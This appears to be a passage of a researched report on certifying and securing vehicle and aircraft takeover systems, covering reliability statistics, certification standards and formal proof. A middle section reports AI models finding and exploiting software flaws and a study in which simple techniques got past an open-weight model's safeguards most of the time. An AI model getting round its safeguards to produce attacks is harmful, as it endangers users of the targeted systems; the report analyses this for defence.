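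People can inspect the on-board computer without being able to change it. A manufacturer could provide recordings through a read-only connection, signed so that later edits can be detected, and give laboratories test units with their own keys. For repairs, a signed permission could open one vehicle's test port for one day. If only the manufacturer can issue these permissions, it can still refuse a critic or an independent garage. Adding another issuer, such as a public authority, would solve this problem but give attackers another target.

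The conflict is sharpest for emergency stops. A police force that could stop any bus by radio would have the same power that worried Ruter, and so would anyone who stole its keys. A physical switch is safer in this respect because the person using it must be at the vehicle and can stop only that one. For example, many electric cars have a marked cable that firefighters can cut to disconnect the high-voltage battery. A vandal could cut it too, but could disable only one car at a time.

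In an aircraft, the nearest equivalent is a circuit breaker that the crew can pull to disconnect faulty equipment. Boeing's uninterruptible autopilot would remove the crew's ability to do this, to make the system more resistant to tampering.

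## Why can resistance to attack not be measured like a failure rate?

Engineers can measure how often a pump or a relay fails, and regulators can compare the result with the limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often an attacker would defeat the locks, keys and signature checks that protect a takeover system. Even without an attacker, testing cannot measure software failure rates as low as one in a billion hours.

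### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, and engineers run it for T hours without a failure. They can work out the highest rate that is consistent with this result:

1. The chance of T hours with no failure is e^(−λT).
2. If λ is high, a clean test is unlikely. Engineers usually rule out any rate that would give a clean test less than 5% of the time.
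3. At the borderline, e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20, or about 3.
4. The test therefore supports, with 95% confidence, an upper limit of about 3/T.

To support a claim that the controller fails no more than once in a billion hours, testers must run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. With 1,000 copies running side by side, the test would still take 340 years.

Two papers from 1993 set out this problem for software. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait on average 1.1 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000. Running the tests faster helps only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. A flight-control computer already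 handles ten or more inputs a second, and each answer must also be checked.

Engineers could instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

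*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing improves a program more slowly over time. Testers find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In records from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

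Regulators have approved aircraft despite this gap. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics and electrical systems at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, as admitting that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

### What past experience adds

An engineer rarely starts from complete ignorance, so Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how earlier beliefs combine with a test. For an observer with no earlier beliefs, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t clean hours is:

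t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, but the chance of another million is only 0.1%. An observer who gives a million clean hours a 50% chance after such a short test must essentially have believed they were likely before it began.

A manufacturer's record could justify some of that belief. If its last *n* products all met the target, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of meeting it too. After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because nobody can confirm that the first ten met a one-in-a-billion target.

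Fleets accumulate many more hours than laboratory tests do. Littlewood and Strigini imagine 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, or roughly 100 million flight hours. If the failure rate meets the target of one in a billion per hour, that fleet has about a 10% chance of suffering the failure, so the target seems reasonable. But even if the whole fleet retires without a failure, its record supports an upper bound of only 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 30 times weaker than the target.

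Those hours count fully only if the software and the conditions stay the same. An update can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* illustrates the effect of changed conditions with a coin that the seller has tested only in summer, indoors and during business hours. The results may not apply when a customer tosses it under other conditions.

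Emergency equipment poses a further problem because it must be judged by how often it fails when somebody needs it. The earlier estimate for Garmin's Autoland assumed one failure in every hundred activations. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 300 real emergencies without a failure, and Autoland has one on record. Test landings add evidence, but they don't reproduce every emergency.

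### What changes when somebody is attacking

Random testing estimates how often ordinary use will produce an input that makes the software fail. An attacker can look for that input and send it on purpose. A failure that would happen by chance once in 5,000 years can then happen as soon as the attacker finds the input, and the 5,000-year figure does not help to predict when that will be.

The rule of 3/T also assumes a constant failure rate. Someone who has found a way into a controller may keep it secret until a war begins or an airline refuses to pay a ransom. Ten years without an attack would look the same whether nobody had found a way in or several people had and were waiting to use it.

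Voting between channels fails when they all run identical software, because a malicious message that exploits a flaw in one channel exploits the same flaw in the others. A shared key defeats voting in much the same way.

An attacker can also repeat a success. Suppose the 1,000 aircraft share a flaw that chance would trigger once in a billion flight hours. Without an attacker, the airline has a 10% risk of losing one aircraft over 30 years. An attacker who can reach the whole fleet and trigger the flaw at will could threaten all 1,000 on the same day.

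### Do separately written programs fail separately?

An obvious remedy is to have a different team write the program for each channel. This method, called N-version programming, dates from the 1970s and relies on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran a million inputs through 27 versions, written separately at two universities from the same specification. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

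Teams can make the same mistake by misreading the specification in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini add that failures can coincide even if the teams work independently, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. For example, suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If the failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in four million, but the pair fails together on one in 4,000.

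The difference matters even more under attack, because an attacker who knows which inputs are hard can send only those, and would need about four attempts on average to make both versions fail.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. As Butler and Finelli point out, experiments can show that unreliable programs fail together but cannot show that extremely reliable ones fail independently. This holds whichever side of the dispute is right. If coincident failures happened once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century would probably include none. Engineers who then assumed independence could estimate the risk at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

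Separate versions still help. In the experiments they were more reliable together than alone, though the gain was smaller than if they had failed independently, and an attacker may need to find two flaws instead of one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with many versions now that AI models write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, the same misunderstanding may appear in each of them. An attacker could also still target something the versions share, such as the voter or a signing key.

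### Ratings in place of rates

Security engineers start with a threat model, which states what they assume an attacker can reach, know and do. They then rate how feasible each attack is. The automotive standard ISO/SAE 21434 includes an example scale that gives an attack more points the more time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Feasibility is "very low" at 25 points or more, "low" at 20 to 24, "medium" at 14 to 19, and "high" at 13 or less.

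The table uses this scale to rate a hypothetical attack that installs altered software on a takeover controller through its maintenance port. The first column of ratings applies at certification, the second after somebody has leaked the confidential design documents, and the third after somebody has also published a tool that automates much of the work.

| Factor | At certification | After the leak | After the tool |
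|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 25 | 18 | 12 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | High |

The controller is identical in all three columns. An inspector gets some warning from a worn bearing, but a leak of information can change the security rating of every aircraft of the type overnight without leaving a trace on any of them.

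The scores also depend on judgment. An assessor who thought the first attack would take a week instead of a month would score it 22 and call it "low". None of the labels corresponds to a probability per flight hour, because the scale measures how difficult an attack is and leaves out how many people want to try it.

A red team, a group of specialists hired to attack the system, can test such judgments, as one did on an unmanned helicopter whose software had been partly proved correct. If the team breaks in, the attack is possible and requires no more resources than the team used. If the team fails after six weeks, the designers learn that these people, with this access and these tools, did not succeed in that time. That result is useful, but it is weak evidence about what a team could do with six months or with the tools of 2030.

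### AI systems that find flaws

AI models can now do much of the work that the scale counts as expertise and time. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks without human help, and at first gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

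Mozilla had a similar experience with its Firefox browser. An earlier Anthropic model led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in one version. Two versions later, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had helped to find, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to better models and partly to better methods of directing them and filtering out false reports.

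Attackers soon had comparable tools. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 model to find vulnerabilities, and in August Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was delaying the release of the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but a US government centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

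Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the delay for Epoch AI, a research group. On Epoch's index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two OpenAI models released in March and April 2026. The best closed models had meanwhile reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some scores come from only a few tests. But the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar delay of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

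An airliner may fly for 30 years. If downloadable models stay about half a year behind the best closed ones, anything the best closed model can do when the aircraft enters service will be available to download within its first year of service. The closed models are improving too. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured the length of hacking tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. That length had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. Nobody can project this over 30 years, but five years at that pace would bring more than ten doublings.

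Suppose an AI model lets a merely proficient attacker carry out the maintenance-port attack within a day. The time score falls from 4 to 0 and the expertise score from 6 to 3, so the total drops from 25 to 18. The rating changes from "very low" to "medium" even though no confidential information has leaked. The remaining points come from confidential knowledge, physical access and equipment, so the port's lock becomes a larger part of the defence.

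### Fixes that help attackers

A published security fix helps attackers find the flaw it corrects, because they can compare the old software with the new. Users are exposed until they install the fix, and this period is called the patch gap.

Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave the AI model GLM-5.3 fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each and without human input. The attacks could steal files from a victim who visited the attacker's web page. The tests took place offline, and the same approach failed against Chrome. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that phones and routers have patch gaps too.

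None of these experiments attacked avionics. Firefox publishes its source code and constantly opens untrusted web pages, whereas a flight computer does neither. But keeping source code secret gives less protection than it used to. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos Preview had turned 8 of 21 fixes for the core of Windows into complete attacks, even though Microsoft does not publish its source code.

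Aircraft also have much longer patch gaps than browsers. Bombardier issued instructions for locking the maintenance ports on its jets three years before the FAA ordered the locks to be fitted. If a software fix took that long, the fleet would be exposed for five times as long as open models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose a controller has 300 exploitable flaws, the manufacturer finds and fixes 90% of them, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each remaining flaw. With 30 flaws left, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the manufacturer fixes 99%, three remain and the chance falls to 27%. If a much simpler controller began with ten flaws, fixing 90% would leave one, and the attacker's chance would be 10%.

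This calculation assumes the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same AI model, the attacker will mostly rediscover flaws that the manufacturer has already fixed, which favours the defence. A model released five years later may find flaws that the first search missed. The manufacturer therefore has to repeat the search with each new generation of models and install the fixes, although every change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier flight hours.

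A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 showed the scale of this work and strained the people who respond to them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the rise in reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Defenders found some of these flaws first, so the rise alone does not show that software is becoming less safe.

### Can security be quantified anyway?

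Some engineers think their profession gives up on quantification too easily. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The paper deals with accidental failures, but similar arguments exist for security and are partly right.

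Some security figures are real probabilities, such as the chance of guessing a 64-bit authentication tag or the one-in-206 success rate of the voltage attack on Tesla's computer. But each covers only one method of attack. An attacker who has stolen the key, for example, can produce valid tags without guessing.

Statistics also work for attacks that happen often. An insurer can estimate next year's thefts of a common car from this year's, at least until thieves get a new tool. There are no past remote takeovers of airliners from which to make such an estimate.

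The cost of an attack is perhaps the most useful measure. The Firefox experiment showed that an attack of that kind costs about $1,000 or less, and a manufacturer could measure the cost of attacking its own controller each year. A falling cost would be a clear warning, but a high cost is less reassuring because it is only the cost of the cheapest method the testers found.

Engineers can estimate the total number of flaws, including those nobody has found. If two red teams each find ten flaws, with two in common, the standard estimate is 10 × 10 / 2 = 50. But both teams tend to find the easy flaws, just as separate programs tend to fail on the hard inputs. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

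Numbers like these can help a manufacturer choose between designs or decide where to spend money, but they cannot support a claim of one successful attack per billion hours. British nuclear regulators faced a similar gap with accidental failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidelines from 1991 under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower risk had to rely on separate safety equipment as well.

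The designer of a takeover system could assume that an attacker will eventually get in. Engineers can then count how many aircraft one stolen key would expose and measure how long an operator takes to replace the key.

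## What do aviation and road-vehicle certification require?

Regulators cannot ask a manufacturer to measure how often attackers will succeed, so they mostly examine how it designed, built and checked its product. For example, a company seeking approval for a takeover system that lands an airliner when both pilots stop responding must complete a long-established process for dealing with mistakes and a newer one for dealing with attacks.

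### How a hazard rating sets the amount of work

Before anyone writes software, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, listing the ways each function can go wrong and rating the worst effect of each. If the takeover system starts by mistake in cruise and the pilots can cancel it, it mostly creates extra work for the crew, but if it starts by mistake near the ground and the pilots cannot cancel it, the aircraft may crash. A mistaken start that the pilots cannot cancel is therefore a catastrophic failure condition, and software that could cause it must meet design assurance level A, the strictest.

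All the later work depends on this rating, which is a judgment and can be wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would counter the movement within seconds. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the software responded to false readings from a single sensor by pushing the nose down, as its requirements specified, and 346 people died in the crashes.

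### The evidence behind level A software

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The standard sets objectives that the manufacturer must show it has met, such as having consistent requirements or tests that cover every requirement. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

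| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount of code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

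For one requirement of the takeover system, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers write the requirement, for example that the system must not take control after a pilot has pressed "cancel".
2. They break it down into detailed requirements, such as how long the press must last.
3. Programmers write the code and record which detailed requirement each part of it implements.
4. Reviewers check the detailed requirements against the original one, and the code against the detailed requirements.
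5. Testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code. They include abnormal inputs, such as a button that sticks.
6. A tool measures which parts of the code the tests ran.

The recorded links are called traceability, and engineers use them in both directions. If a requirement leads to no code, somebody forgot a function. Programmers must justify or remove any code that doesn't lead back to a requirement. The last step, structural coverage, finds code that no test ran, which means that a test or requirement is missing or that the code should not be there. A learned component fits this scheme poorly because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line.

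### An example of modified condition/decision coverage

The level A requirement in the last column of the table is called modified condition/decision coverage. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software makes this decision:

take over if (button pressed OR no response from the crew) AND NOT cancelled

Four tests are enough:

| Test | Button pressed | No response | Cancelled | System takes over |
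|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the button and have different outcomes, so the button independently affects the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the missing response, and tests 1 and 4 for the cancellation.

Test 1 alone would run every statement, as level C requires, and tests 1 and 2 together would produce both outcomes, as level B requires. Neither level's coverage rule requires a test of a cancelled takeover, so a program that read the wrong input for the cancel button could satisfy both. A tester working from the requirements should still catch the mistake, but level A's coverage rule requires the cancelled-takeover test regardless.

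The rule can also be met with relatively few tests. A decision with three conditions has eight possible combinations of inputs, and one with 20 has more than a million, yet 21 well-chosen tests can be enough for the larger one, and the other combinations may go untested.

### A correct program can still obey an attacker

All four tests assume that their inputs are genuine. If somebody forges the message that reports a pressed button, the software takes over, exactly as in test 1. A reviewer would find no error in the code, because the flaw is a missing requirement that the message carry a valid authentication tag. An assessment of accidental failures may never prompt anyone to write that requirement.

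DO-178C helps security in some ways. Tests with abnormal inputs remove some of the bugs that attackers exploit, and a hidden function in its own block of code stands out because it matches no requirement. But a skilled insider would hide the function inside code that has a legitimate purpose.

In the US, the FAA's proposed regulation *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) similarly describes the agency's existing airworthiness rules as "inadequate and inappropriate" for the vulnerabilities that come with connected aircraft.

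### The added security process

Three documents from RTCA fill this gap. DO-326A (2014) sets out the process, DO-356A (2018) describes methods, and DO-355A (2020) covers aircraft in service. EUROCAE publishes them as ED-202A, ED-203A and ED-204A. The FAA approves each applicant's plan for showing compliance, so the applicable edition can differ between projects.

For the takeover system, the steps are these:

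1. Engineers define the security scope: what needs protection, where its boundary lies and who can reach it. The FAA lists possible ways in, including maintenance laptops, airport gate networks, USB devices, pilots' tablets and data from GPS.
2. They identify threat conditions, the counterpart of failure conditions. One would be that an attacker makes the system take over and ignore the cancel button. They rate its severity much as they would rate an accidental failure.
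3. They work out the routes by which an attacker could bring this about, such as loading altered software from a mechanic's laptop, and judge how feasible each route is.
4. They add security measures, such as signature checks, a gateway and a lock on the port, until they consider the remaining risk acceptable.
5. They test the measures, and also try to defeat them.
6. They write instructions for keeping the protection working throughout the aircraft's life.

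DO-356A uses the term "refutation" for testers' attempts to defeat the security measures. An ordinary test checks that the computer rejects a file with a bad signature. In refutation, testers look for any way to get altered software running, using damaged files, random inputs or steps in an unexpected order. The old-version attack on Tesla's wall charger exploited the sort of flaw that refutation ought to find, because every individual update step worked as designed. If the testers fail to defeat the measures, the result has the same limits as any unsuccessful red-team attack.

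The last step requires airlines to do something that isn't part of traditional maintenance, which is to set up a network security programme for aircraft whose approval depends on one. According to GAO, the programme covers who may access the aircraft's networks and software, and how the airline will recognise, respond to and recover from a security event.

This process has no equivalent to the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Under the proposed US rule, the applicant would have to reduce security risks "as necessary", and the head of the FAA would decide whether the applicant had done enough.

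### US rules still apply one aircraft at a time

For now, the FAA mostly imposes security requirements on large aeroplanes through special conditions, which are rules for a single design with features that the general regulations did not foresee. The agency started with the Boeing 787, and its *Special Conditions* for the 787-8 cite possible connections to satellite links, email and the internet. The FAA issued 68 sets of cybersecurity conditions from 2013 to 2022, and each took about 170 hours of staff time.

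A set published on 1 June 2026 shows how brief they are. Honeywell wants to install a digital system in the Boeing 757-200, an airliner from the 1980s, that would connect its previously isolated electronics to airline networks, satellite services and the internet. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) impose three requirements on Honeywell:

- It must protect the aircraft's electronic systems from unauthorised sources outside the aircraft, including access that maintenance work might open up.
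- It must identify and assess the security threats and put effective protection in place.
- It must give the operator procedures for keeping the aircraft airworthy, covering later modifications that might weaken the protection.

The binding text does not specify any algorithm, test or standard. The FAA did not invite comments beforehand because it had received no substantive comments on earlier versions of the same wording.

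Honeywell is also modifying the Dassault Falcon 900EX, a business jet, for which the FAA issued two sets of conditions on 18 June. One resembles the 757 text and covers outside connections, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Hack-Proof Rules for Falcon 900EX Jet* (2026). The other covers access from inside the aircraft because, as the Department of Transportation summary explains, the new system includes wired and wireless networks on board. Honeywell must also isolate or protect the aircraft's electronics from unauthorised sources in the cabin.

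The FAA has been slow to adopt a general rule that would replace most of these documents. An expert group recommended one in August 2016, and Congress told the FAA in 2018 to consider it. European regulators, who had taken part in the group, adopted the recommended wording in July 2020. The FAA proposed its own version in August 2024. In July 2026 GAO still described the rule as a proposal, and the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, updated on 15 September, does not list it among the final rules.

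A separate proposal from June 2026 would turn other frequently used special conditions into standard rules. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) describes changes to rules on subjects such as emergency exits, lavatory fire protection and thrust-reverser controls, but none on cybersecurity.

The delay matters less than the rule's omissions, because the FAA intends the general rule to require what the special conditions already do. It expects the change to save the agency about $92,000 a year. The rule would exclude jamming and physical sabotage such as cutting wires. It would also cover only large aeroplanes and their engines and propellers, because the FAA considers its existing rules sufficient for small aeroplanes and helicopters.

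Europe added explicit security requirements for those smaller aircraft too. This difference affects takeover systems because the best-known one in civil service, Garmin's Autoland, flies on light aircraft. The King Air that Autoland landed near Denver would fall outside the proposed US rule.

### Europe also regulates the organisations

An attacker can undermine a secure aircraft design by stealing the manufacturer's signing key or infecting a mechanic's laptop. Two EU regulations, together known as Part-IS, therefore apply to the organisations that handle aircraft as well as those that design them. They have covered aircraft designers, manufacturers and airports since October 2025, and airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services since February 2026.

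Each organisation must run an information security management system. It must identify security risks that could affect flight safety, put named people in charge of them, monitor for incidents, and report serious ones to its authority within 72 hours. This approach is suited to defending against attacks that pass through several companies, but inspectors can check an airline's procedures more easily than they can find its weaknesses.

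### What auditors found in the FAA's oversight

In 2020 GAO compared the FAA's oversight of avionics security with what it considered the elements of an effective programme, and found four gaps. The FAA had not ranked cybersecurity against its other safety concerns, had no avionics cybersecurity training programme for its inspectors, had no guidance on independent testing of new designs, and did not include periodic tests in its monitoring of aircraft in service. The FAA rejected only the recommendation that addressed the last gap.

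GAO was more favourable in its July 2026 report, finding that the FAA's certification process, together with the proposed rule, matches all seven practices GAO had drawn from government and industry standards. The applicant submits a risk assessment, FAA engineers review the design, and the applicant builds a prototype and tests it to show that the protections work. The FAA approves the test plans and reviews the results.

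The two reports are compatible because they cover different things. In 2026 the auditors compared documents with recommended practices and interviewed officials and companies. They did not carry out or commission test attacks on an aircraft. Their finding shows that the FAA asks for the right steps, but gives little information about how well a particular company carries them out.

A 2024 law requires the FAA to set a process and timeline for regularly screening software-based equipment for signs of compromise. This would add some checking after an aircraft's initial approval. Remote attestation before departure would be one way to do the screening.

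### Cars: an approved manufacturer, then an approved vehicle

The automotive standard ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers a vehicle's cybersecurity from concept to the end of support. Engineers rate how feasible each attack is and how it would affect safety, money, operation and privacy. They combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. The standard also requires manufacturers and suppliers to agree in writing who does which part of the work.

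Companies follow ISO/SAE 21434 voluntarily, but UN Regulation 155 is law in the countries that apply it. In the EU it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. Before approving any vehicle type, an authority audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then applies for approval of each type and must show how it dealt with a long list of threats, from false messages to corrupted updates.

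The authority or its technical service must also test a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's older electronics did not comply with the regulation and a redesign would have cost too much. The United States does not apply the regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own cars against federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity.

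UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must protect updates from tampering, record which software each approved system runs, and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval before releasing the update. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state, a requirement that can conflict with rollback protection.

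The UN rules on automated driving rely on these two regulations. Under Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a manufacturer shows that its system withstands cyberattacks by complying with Regulation 155, and that its updates are safe by complying with Regulation 156. In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems. The draft requires an audited safety management system and a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

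Road authorities have a more regular opportunity to reassess a manufacturer than aviation authorities do, because the manufacturer's certificate expires. But the road rules require much less detailed evidence about the software itself, and Regulation 155 has nothing like the 71 objectives of level A.

### Fast patches and slow approval

A security flaw is best fixed as soon as somebody discovers it, but changing approved software means repeating some of the work that supported the approval. If one line of a level A program changes, engineers must work out what else the change could affect, review the new code, repeat the affected tests and measure coverage again. Traceability makes this manageable because engineers can follow links from the changed line to the relevant requirements and tests. The regulator may then have to approve the change before airlines install it on each aircraft.

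Aircraft owners may also put off a fix until a regulator makes it compulsory, which the FAA can do with an airworthiness directive. The FAA ordered the maintenance ports on Bombardier's jets to be locked about six months after Canada did, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). In 2020, GAO listed unpatched commercial software first among the ways avionics could become vulnerable.

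Skipping the checks may not be safer. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each month of using a known flaw to cause an accident somewhere in a fleet, and full approval of the fix takes six months. Waiting for approval leaves a risk of about 6% that attackers cause an accident. Releasing the fix within a week cuts that risk to about 0.25%, but adds the chance that the fix itself causes an accident. Rushing is safer only if that added chance is below about 5.75%. If attackers have only a 0.01% chance each month, the limit falls to less than 0.06%.

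Engineers can roughly estimate the risk of a rushed patch from past changes, but nobody can estimate the risk of an attack that way, and the published fix may help attackers.

Designers can ease the dilemma by putting the software most likely to need patches, such as the programs that handle internet connections, on a separate computer from the flight controls. Changing that software then leaves most of the level A evidence intact. But the separate computer may also hold the gateway that keeps intruders out, so engineers cannot treat its software as unimportant.

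An airline could also switch off a vulnerable connection until the fix is ready. This would usually be acceptable for an emergency takeover system on an aircraft with two healthy pilots, but not if the system had replaced one of the pilots, because the aircraft could not safely fly without the system.

### Does approving the process make the product secure?

Aviation's record is the best argument for this kind of approval. Airliners have relied on critical software since the 1980s, and investigators have traced few, if any, fatal crashes to code that failed to meet its requirements. The MCAS accidents came from bad requirements and a bad hazard rating, which detailed checks of the code could not fix.

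It is uncertain how much DO-178C contributes to safety, because the same companies also use redundant computers, employ experienced engineers and keep pilots on board who can take over. No one has compared a fleet built to the standard's 71 objectives with one built without them.

Critics object that this kind of approval only documents effort. A company can hold every review, file every form and still produce a weak design, because the reviewers may overlook the same flaws as the designers. The number of objectives is also a poor measure of the result. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives and some additional independent checks, and no one has measured how much safer those make the software.

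The objection is stronger for security than for accidental errors. When a mistake causes an aircraft to crash, investigators publish the cause and regulators change the process. The present rules reflect decades of such corrections. The security process has had almost no feedback of this kind, since GAO knows of no successful attack on avionics. The lack of known attacks could mean that the process works, or that few capable people have tried.

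There is a little more evidence about how well regulation works for cars, and it is mixed. Researchers at the January 2026 hacking contest found 76 flaws a year and a half after Regulation 155 became compulsory for all new cars in the EU. However, many of the targets were chargers, which the regulation does not cover, and nobody knows how many flaws there would have been without it.

Still, no direct measurement of security exists that could replace examining the process, and the examination has modest benefits. A manufacturer that must define the system's boundary will at least discover that the maintenance port is on it, and one that must write instructions for the airline has to decide who replaces a stolen key. An engineer who followed only DO-178C might never have considered either issue.

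The weakest point is that the manufacturer controls who carries out the attacks in refutation. It can use its own staff or choose the testers, and it has little reason to pay for more testing once six weeks have found nothing. Regulators could require a separate team with full design documents and a budget the manufacturer doesn't control. They could also require the exercise to be repeated every few years as attackers' tools improve. GAO made a related recommendation in 2020, on safe independent testing of the fleet.

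## How much can mathematical proof guarantee?

A red team that fails to break into a controller has tried only some of the possible attacks. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, can rule out a whole class of attacks at once, provided that engineers have written down the right property and the computer behaves as they assume. In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, trusted this method enough to let a red team attack a helicopter in flight with people aboard.

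### Proving one property for every execution

Suppose a drone's computer runs flight control, a data logger and camera software. An attacker might take over the camera software through its Wi-Fi connection, so the designers want a guarantee that the camera software cannot write to flight-control memory.

They start with a simple model. A kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, keeps a table of which program may write to which block of memory. Programs cannot write to the table itself. They can ask the kernel for only two things:

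- **Write:** the kernel changes a block of memory if the table lets that program write there, and otherwise refuses.
- **Share:** a program gives another program a copy of one of its own permissions, if a fixed list of channels connects the two.

The proof then checks every kind of step:

1. When the computer starts, the camera program has no permission to write to flight-control memory.
2. Suppose this is still true at some later moment. A write changes a block of memory but not the table, so it stays true.
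3. A share gives a new permission to the receiving program. If a channel leads from flight control to the camera, flight control could pass on its own permission, and the proof fails.
4. The designers delete that channel, but the proof still fails, because flight control can share with the logger and the logger can share with the camera.
5. They delete every channel that leads to the camera program. No share can now give it anything, so the property survives this step too.

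Every execution of the model is a sequence of writes and shares. The property holds at the start and neither operation can break it, so it always holds, whatever an attacker makes the camera program request. Testing could not establish this, because with ten possible requests at each step there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 requests, which would take about three million years to run at a million sequences a second.

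People make mistakes in long proofs, so engineers write the proofs in a formal language and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) describes one proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, whose core of a few tens of thousands of lines of code does all the checking.

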